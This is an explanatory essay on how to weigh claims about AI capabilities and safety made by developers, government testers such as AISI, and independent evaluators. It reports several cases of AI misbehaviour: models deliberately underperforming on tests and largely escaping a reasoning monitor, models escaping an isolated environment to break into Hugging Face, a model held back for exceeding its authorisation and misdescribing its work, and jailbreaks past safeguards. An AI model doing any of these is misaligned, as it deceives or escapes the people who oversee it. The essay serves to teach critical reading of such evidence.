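# Government evaluators and AI companies as sources of claims about what AI can do

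## What is a capability claim, and who can test one?

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can or cannot do, including what harm it could help someone do. Most claims about the newest models come from the companies that build and sell them. Since 2023 some governments have run their own testing bodies, and some non-profit and private organisations also test models. Nearly everyone else reads the results with no way to repeat the tests.

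On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI says that Astra, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of hardened software and build working attacks on them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. Readers cannot test this claim themselves, because the public version of the model refuses most requests of this kind and OpenAI has not named the software that Astra broke into, since the flaws may still be open. They have to rely on OpenAI's description of its own experiments, some results from outsiders to whom OpenAI gave access, and their existing opinion of OpenAI.

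### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or protections. Developers report their evaluations in a system card, which they issue with a model to describe its tests, risks and protections (some call it a model card or a safety report). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evaluation that bears most directly on the Astra claim. OpenAI's security experts gave the model the source code of a widely used web browser, working copies of the program and ordinary debugging tools, and told it to find unknown flaws and use them to break in. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The experts then found that the copy it had broken into lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official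 release, which took another 12 hours.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. In the browser test, it included web access, a setting that lets the model reason at length, and up to 64 helper agents. The same model might well have failed with less elicitation.

Safeguards are the measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers train models to refuse some requests, run classifiers that scan conversations and block answers, and ban accounts. A model's safeguards are separate from its ability, and they can greatly change its test results. OpenAI reports that under standard protections, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that asked for proof-of-concept exploits. It completed 92% in Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *System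 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released under two names with different levels of safeguards.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or hold back a model. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The expert-led runs that OpenAI describes in detail involved one browser and one operating-system kernel. OpenAI also had benchmark scores and outside tests, but it used its own judgement to go from those results to a conclusion about "many" systems.

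### Can, cannot, and safe to release

The Astra card contains three kinds of claims. OpenAI says the model can do something in cybersecurity. It says Astra falls short of a threshold called High in AI self-improvement, the ability to advance AI research itself. OpenAI's leadership also determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, which is a claim that the model is safe to release.

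One genuine success is enough to show that an AI can do something. If the exploit works, the AI has the ability, whatever the tester hoped to find. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of the affected software, so at least those makers can check them.

Even a success may not be genuine. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI warns that exposure to old flaws in training may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and exploited that instead.

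A success also shows only what a model can do under the test's conditions. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's next flagship succeeded in all 12 attempts, once with about $50 worth of computing. AISI had tested a version without the public model's safeguards against cyberattacks. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which draws on the Guardian's reporting, adds that the network was simpler than a real one, with no cloud services, no real users and no security staff on watch. The result is firm evidence that the model has the ability, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary customer could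 use it or whether defenders would notice the attack.

Failures are much harder to interpret. Irregular, a private security lab, tried GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded against a hardened browser and a hardened kernel, so Irregular's result alone might have misled readers about the model's limits. The two sets of results may both be right, because the targets differed and OpenAI let Astra use the web, while Irregular worked without public internet access.

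A model can also fail a question because it declines to answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat. The warning line is 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63%, below the warning line, but many of the missing marks were refusals. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get a cautious upper limit, the score rose to 90%.

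A model can also sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was nearly 100%. Astra was told to underperform, so the experiment isn't evidence that it does so unasked. But OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it did.

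The suspicion that models deliberately underperform on tests already affects how people read results. Outside testers disagreed about the biological abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous model, while SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found gains on some tests and losses on others. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the most likely explanation is that the model detected the tests and deliberately underperformed. This is a guess, and the disagreement could also come from differences in the tests or in how well each group drew out the model's abilities.

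A claim that a model cannot do something depends on assumptions about the test, even when the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra is below its Critical threshold in biology because the model did not reach the pass mark on four evaluations. In one, it had to predict laboratory measurements of how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells using the matching receptor from 35 mammals. OpenAI presents this task as a stand-in for more dangerous design work. It set the pass mark after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing one was difficult. If the task is a poor stand-in or the pass mark is misplaced, the conclusion does not hold, even if every score is correct.

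OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model might do, and AISI attached the same warning to Zero Energy. Claims that AI cannot do something also go out of date quickly. In September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below the High threshold for self-improvement, and by November 17 it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which meets that threshold. The newer model does not make the September finding wrong, but if read as a claim about AI in general, that finding was out of date after about ten weeks.

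A claim that a model is safe to release covers everything above plus the model's safeguards. The burden of proof is reversed for safeguards, because one working attack shows that they can fail, while many failed attacks show only that those attackers did not get through. Four private organisations looked for serious jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's protections) and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures. These results are more reassuring the harder the testers tried. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search used 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, which is a substantial effort, but attackers can keep trying after launch without a deadline.

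Even with perfect measurements, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the public evaluators decline to do so. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, rules out designating any system "safe" and leaves responsibility for release decisions to others. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that the science is too young for outside tests to work as certification.

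### Who tests, and what they can see

Developers have the fullest view of a model. They hold its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), know how they trained it, and can run it with or without safeguards. When OpenAI's own testers attacked one of its models, they could see the model's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, which outside users cannot.

AISI is a British government research organisation that tests leading models before and after release. Developers also give it some privileged information about how they work, but its information is still incomplete. For the GPT-6 Astra card, AISI examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, but it had limited time and did not complete the agentic part of the work. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it expected were missing.

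CAISI, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, is the American counterpart, and the two institutes have tested models jointly. The White House also has a voluntary review for new models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that Astra went through this review and that officials asked for no changes to the safety measures. Both statements came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so the report relies on the developer for its account of what the government concluded.

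Outside government, the non-profit METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour. Such evaluators usually test whatever versions a developer supplies, though a few now have staff working inside the companies. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why access to these versions is useful. SecureBio received several versions of the model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. One early version, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Testing only the public configuration would have missed the weakness, because every version with full safeguards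 refused all such requests.

Epoch AI, a research group, works mostly from public evidence, such as published scores and its own runs of released models. Mowshowitz notes that Epoch's capabilities index put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Such work needs little permission from developers, but it misses whatever they keep private.

| Source | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
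|---|---|---|
| Developers | Weights, training information, private reasoning, versions with and without safeguards | Rivals' unreleased models |
| AISI | Models before release, some of them without safeguards; some information on development methods | Anything a developer does not share |
| CAISI | Models before release, where a developer agrees | Anything a developer does not share |
| METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | The versions a developer supplies, sometimes without safeguards | Weights and full training information |
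| Epoch AI | Public products, published scores, company statements | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards |

### Conflict of interest

The company that develops an AI system is best placed to know what the system can do, but it also has a product to sell. This is a conflict of interest, which means that what a source stands to gain or lose could sway its judgement. A source can have a conflict of interest without lying, just as a judge who owns shares in a company can pass that company's case to a colleague without admitting to any wrongdoing.

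OpenAI is in such a position whenever it reports on its own models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that OpenAI believes the new model is the best in the world for scientists, and gives the price list in the next paragraph. OpenAI also decides whether the model's protections are good enough. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names an internal advisory group that may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that may oversee them. Public testers fit the same definition. AISI credits third-party evaluators with an "absence of conflicts of interest", but it needs developers' cooperation to see unreleased models, and it has its own reasons to recommend independent testing.

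British prime minister Rishi Sunak argued for a public tester in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (October 2023). He pointed out that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that they had incentives to build the best models fastest. "We should not rely on them marking their own homework," he said, and he announced the institute that became AISI. A few days later, the UK government added that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, that outsiders could not verify the results, and that the state could offer testing "independent of commercial pressures".

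The argument that companies should not mark their own homework supports testing by any competent outsider, whether a university, a charity or a state. Sunak argued for a government body on the further ground that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supports outside testing. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach that includes third-party evaluation, but acknowledges that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, a problem that changing the evaluator does not solve. Sunak also did not propose to make testing compulsory. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, and the institute began with the access that companies had chosen to give.

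## What does a developer gain or lose by what its safety report says?

Knowing that a developer has a conflict of interest does not tell a reader whether to adjust its claims up or down, because the same result can both help and hurt the developer. A frightening result in cybersecurity may impress a bank that wants its software checked, but it may also alarm a regulator and oblige the developer to spend weeks on new protections. Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework suggests that a biased company will give itself a high mark, but in a safety report it is hard to tell which result would count as one.

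| What the developer describes | Reasons to exaggerate it | Reasons to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| Useful ability | Customers, investors, a higher share price | The same skill may cross a danger threshold |
| Dangerous ability | Attention, prestige, rules that burden rivals | Costly safeguards, delay, government restrictions |
| Strength of safeguards | A case for release, customers' trust | Lawsuits and embarrassment if the safeguards fail |

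### Customers and investors

Anthropic made public its plan to sell shares on October 26, 2026. The sale could raise as much as $100 billion and value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of the year, up from $787 million a year earlier, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz considers the third-quarter growth slow for this company and attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than its rivals'.

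A model's reputation affects income quickly because customers pay by use, which Anthropic calls "pay-for-intelligence". Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers brought in about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity, and it owes much of that money even if demand falls short.

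Anthropic's share price also depends on a claim about what AI will be able to do. Anthropic in effect told investors that its market is worth $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It reached the figure by estimating the value of all the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025. The figure matters to shareholders only if AI can come to do a good part of that work.

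Charging customers by use also limits how much a developer can exaggerate. A firm that pays for Claude to write software soon finds out whether Claude can do it, and may switch to a competitor if not. A developer can exaggerate more safely about what buyers can't test, such as unreleased models or abilities it expects in two years.

### What a dangerous result costs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the policy that turns test results into obligations. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

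On August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the rating and described the consequences. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and had trained Astra to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests as a result, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. New monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to security, and interrupted tasks that customers ran through their own software would stop altogether. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also conceded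 that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

The rating did not cause all of these burdens. In July two OpenAI models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back one large run until August 28. It would probably have tightened its security regardless of Astra's rating. Still, if OpenAI had rated Astra High, the level it first gave a model for cybersecurity in February, it would have had no formal duty to protect Astra during development. A developer in that position benefits from finding that its model falls just short of the higher level.

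Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that the same incentive affects test design, because companies set up evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch. They reason from commercial incentives and other industries, so their argument is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that any particular AI company designed its tests this way.

OpenAI reported the more serious rating for Astra. The Dukakis Institute credits it with disclosing "facts against its own interest", but objects that OpenAI both wrote the scale and assigned the rating. The disclosure was also not entirely against OpenAI's interest, because buyers learn from a "Critical" rating that the model is extremely capable. Altman was promoting Astra for its capability, telling CNBC that it represented a "new capability level" and would drive a boom in entrepreneurship and scientific discovery,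 according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI's warnings about false alarms and interrupted tasks are more clearly against its interest, since no customer wants either.

### Danger as marketing

Some critics suspect AI companies of the opposite fault, making their products sound more dangerous than they are. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Regulatory capture is an industry's bending of regulation to its own ends. On this theory, a company frightens politicians into passing rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses warnings of human extinction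 as "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

A related complaint is that a developer gains prestige by calling its product too dangerous to sell, because this makes the product sound very good. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that Anthropic had described its models as munitions in its press releases and "called it a brand".

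The accusers have interests too. Nvidia sells chips, and developers would need fewer of them in a slowdown. Sacks is an investor. Having an interest doesn't make their accusations wrong or Anthropic's warnings false.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety rules that would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems. Lehane would exempt startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier, and says the rules should not be used to indirectly restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lehane also argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories now largely write their own rules.

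The exemption addresses the complaint about startups. It helps a company that is about to catch up with the leaders less, because its obligations would begin just as it became a serious competitor. But almost any rule based on ability has this effect, and OpenAI would be among the first companies bound by this one.

A warning that benefits a developer can still be true. AISI's Zero Energy result supports developers' warnings about cybersecurity, and AISI has no model to sell. No comparable test supports the forecast that AI could wipe out humanity, so it is much harder to settle whether developers are exaggerating that risk.

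A developer can also lose by saying its model is dangerous. Anthropic introduced its Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly, and later sold Fable 5, which puts safeguards around the same underlying model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Officials had learned of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

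The government lifted the controls 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's sales that quarter averaged about $127 million a day, but it lost only part of that income because its older models stayed on sale. It had also just filed confidentially to go public, and Kahn noted that the order could put investors off. To end the restrictions, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them itself, DW reported. It also added filters that block more cybersecurity work.

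The episode is weaker evidence against the marketing theory than it may seem. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, so it had probably not expected this consequence when it publicised the danger. The administration had also quarrelled with the company earlier over military use of its models, and some observers saw the order as further punishment.

Anthropic's emphasis also changed with its interests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the jailbreak was narrow, that the demonstration had found only minor, already known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do as much. Both this and its earlier position may be right, because the earlier one concerned Mythos without safeguards and the statement concerned one way around the safeguards. Every developer has known since June that a government may act on a frightening claim,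 so OpenAI knew this when it rated Astra Critical in September.

### Pressures towards candour

When a developer sells shares, US investors can sue over important falsehoods and omissions in its prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus devotes over 90 pages to risks. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports. But a company protects itself by listing a danger, so a long list is weak evidence of how seriously its managers take each item. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to humanity in the filing, mentioning extinction only briefly and treating misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary business problem.

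According to the news site The State of AI, Anthropic would give opposing lawyers and hostile senators a damaging admission if it used the language of its own safety staff, but milder language would contradict one of its own alignment science leads, who has spoken publicly under his own name. Laws are also starting to cover safety policies outside share sales, and OpenAI now publishes a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European requirements.

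A developer that expects its staff to talk has more reason to get its figures right, because employees can embarrass a company whose public account differs from what they have seen. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and said the leading companies were not doing enough about it. He was judging the industry, though, and did not expose a false figure in a safety report.

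Outsiders can check some claims once a product is on sale. Anthropic says that its own teams, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers still found a way past them. Anthropic had claimed only that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and had said that narrower ones existed, so Amazon's finding did not contradict it. Amazon was not a disinterested outsider, since it owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing capacity.

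Claims about unreleased models and internal tests are much harder to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Developers that give outsiders private access can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work.

A developer also has a long-run reputation to protect. Lehane argues that a technical lead will matter little if people do not trust AI enough to adopt it. Concern for its reputation gives a company more reason to be honest about anything likely to become public than about a failed test that nobody outside the company will hear of.

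### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorisation and in how it described its work to users. It was less prone to "laziness" than earlier models, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. The launch had been due in October, and OpenAI had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

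The decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not arrive until mid-November, and in the meantime Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that same month, so its customers already had new products, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon.

Delaying the model also had benefits for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the announcement a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. Visible restraint was useful to the company at that point. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because businesses do not want software that exceeds its permissions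 and misdescribes its work.

Jain's account of the faults is a statement against interest, meaning one that harms whoever makes it if people believe it. It is good evidence that the faults were real, since OpenAI had little reason to invent them. The delay is fair evidence that OpenAI will give up some weeks of sales over a safety problem, but poor evidence of what it would do if a replacement were a year away or if customers would never notice the problem. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have disclosed the faults unprompted. By November OpenAI was citing the delay as an example of how it paces its releases.

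### Promises to pause

A company can remove some of this doubt by committing in advance to stop if a test gives a certain result. But reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified levels of danger, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risks. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

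Seven reviewers graded the nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public material, and only five companies answered the institute's survey. The institute and several of its reviewers are promoting a cause, so their grades deserve the same caution as a company's report. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That objection concerns Mistral's grade and does not affect the finding about pauses, which readers can check by comparing old and new policies.

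Anthropic made the best-known change. In September 2023 it promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, and in February 2026 it dropped that promise. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, describes the replacement as a set of published goals that the company grades itself against. The post puts Anthropic's value at around $4 billion when it made the promise. By June 2026 investors had valued it at $965 billion, so a pause would have put far more money at risk.

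Anthropic's stated reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accordingly includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic is willing to admit outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The argument is reasonable, but every leading developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, none will stop.

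OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, which makes one company's safeguards depend partly on how its least cautious rival behaves.

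Some new rules are stricter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls and described its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Developers also still slow down at times, though they have kept more discretion over when to do so. Besides OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026).

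If a developer is no longer committed to pausing when a model crosses a threshold, it loses less by admitting the crossing in a safety report, and has less reason to understate the danger. The admission is therefore also weaker evidence that the developer is candid.

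## How can a safety report mislead when every number in it is true?

A developer that wants its model to look safe can usually manage it without stating anything false. Before testing, it decides which dangers to look for, which version of the model to examine, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities and what score would be worrying. Afterwards, it decides which results to publish, how to word them and when to release them. Most of these decisions have no single right answer, so the developer can choose the convenient one each time.

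### Choosing the tests

If nobody tests a model for a particular danger, its safety report will contain no bad score for that danger. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what seven companies had published about the dangerous abilities of their leading models. The table shows its ratings for level of detail. "Scheming" means secretly working towards goals that the developer did not intend.

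| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (Anthropic) | High | High | High | High |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Moderate | High | High | High |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | High, from an outside tester |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Minimal | Minimal | Nothing | Nothing |
| R1 (DeepSeek), Grok 3 (xAI), GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

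The institute could find no card for Grok 3. xAI may have run no tests on the model, or it may have run some and not published the results. A detailed report can also describe poor tests, but Anthropic's 122-page report at least gave critics something to dispute.

The developer also chooses which version of the model to test. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies reported dangerous abilities before adding safeguards, after adding them, or both. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refuse, and Google's card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses may score low even if a jailbreak would release the ability. High scores from a model without safeguards don't show what an ordinary user could get out of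 it.

The two can differ widely, as with Astra's 2.4% and 92% on exploit tasks. If OpenAI had published only the 2.4%, its card would still have been true, but many readers would have thought the model nearly harmless.

Results also depend on elicitation, meaning how testers prompt and equip the model. OpenAI gave Astra helper agents and more than a day. A developer hoping for a low score could instead ask once, give the model no tools and truthfully report that it failed. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) read 20 evaluation reports on leading models and found that only some described in detail the software that testers had built around the model. Readers of the other reports can't easily tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testers didn't draw it out.

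A score also means little without a comparison, and the developer chooses the comparison. OpenAI's warning line of 80% on its biology questions reflects experts' pooled answers, which usually beat individual ones. Astra's 63% looks modest next to that line. If a typical single expert scored 60%, OpenAI could have written, just as truthfully, that the model did better than a typical expert. OpenAI did also print its less comfortable upper limit of 90%.

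The choice of threshold can also mislead, because it determines which models count as dangerous. Bowen and colleagues gave four models chemistry questions relevant to weapons and, separately, requests of the kind an attacker might make. For illustration, they set thresholds at 60% of questions answered correctly and 20% of requests fulfilled. GPT-4o exceeded both, with at least 70% on the questions and 50% on the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on the questions, so it counted as less capable. If the threshold had been 50%, the same score would have put it in the more capable group with GPT-4o and o1. Bowen and colleagues admit that their thresholds are arbitrary. Developers put more thought into theirs, but they may already have a fair idea of what their next model can do when they set them.

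### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show how much a party can gain by choosing the test, even if it reports the result honestly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to report everything his investigation finds, but he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

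With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is only 30% likely to be guilty. A perfect investigation would get the prosecutor a conviction rate of 30%. He does better with one that is imperfect in the right way. He designs it to incriminate every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this happens:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result | Total |
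|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The judge sees 60 incriminating results. She knows how the investigation works, so she knows that half of these defendants are innocent. At exactly 50% she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. (If she needed a probability of guilt slightly above 50%, the prosecutor could design the investigation to clear a few more innocent people.) She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

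The prosecutor has told no lies and the judge has reasoned correctly, but the investigation hasn't made her verdicts any more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone without it, she would have been right 70 times out of 100. With it, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 of the innocent, so she is still right 70 times out of 100.

A developer can be in the prosecutor's position, with a regulator as the judge. Suppose 30 models in 100 are safe, and the regulator approves any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The developer wins the most approvals with a test that every safe model passes, along with three in seven of the unsafe ones. The regulator then approves 60 models, 30 of which are unsafe. A set of crude, obviously dangerous requests might work as such a test, because safe models refuse them all and so do many unsafe ones.

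A stricter regulator is harder to exploit. If a share *p* of models is safe and the regulator requires confidence *t* that a model is safe, where *t* is larger than *p*, the developer can win approval for at most *p*/*t* of all models. With the figures above, that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the regulator requires 90% confidence, the maximum falls to 33%, and only about 3 of every 33 approved models are unsafe.

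The story also suggests that bad results deserve more trust than good ones. The investigation never clears a guilty defendant, because the prosecutor has no reason to give up a possible conviction. Similarly, a developer that wants approval has no reason to design a test that safe models fail, so a failure is strong evidence of a problem, while a pass is only just enough to persuade. This holds only if failing is bad for the developer, but a frightening cybersecurity result can be good publicity.

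Real AI testing differs from the story because the judge knows exactly how the investigation works, while readers of a system card often don't know how the tests work. The prosecutor also can't hide a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to similar settings, such as medical trials that researchers must enter in a public registry before they enrol any patients. AI developers generally face no such rule and can look at their results before deciding what to publish. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this freedom gives a sender no advantage over committing to report everything when the reader is rational and allows for it. It helps the sender when readers assume that the published results are all the results.

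### Publishing the best of many

Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 70 on some test. Luck moves any single result up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The company tests all ten and publishes the highest score.

One variant has about a 7% chance of reaching 73 by luck. The chance that all ten fall short is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%, so at least one reaches 73 about half the time. On average, the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 70 + 1.54 × 2, or about 73.1. With 27 variants, it would be about 74. If the company retested the winner on new questions, it should expect a score of 70.

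The same calculation applies to measures of risk. If ten equally risky versions give harmful answers to 10% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the lowest rate among them will probably be about 8.5%.

Most of the dispute over this problem has concerned Chatbot Arena, an influential public ranking of models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points would win about 64% of the votes between them.

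In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. It credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, LMArena, which runs the ranking, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. The public version later ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o.

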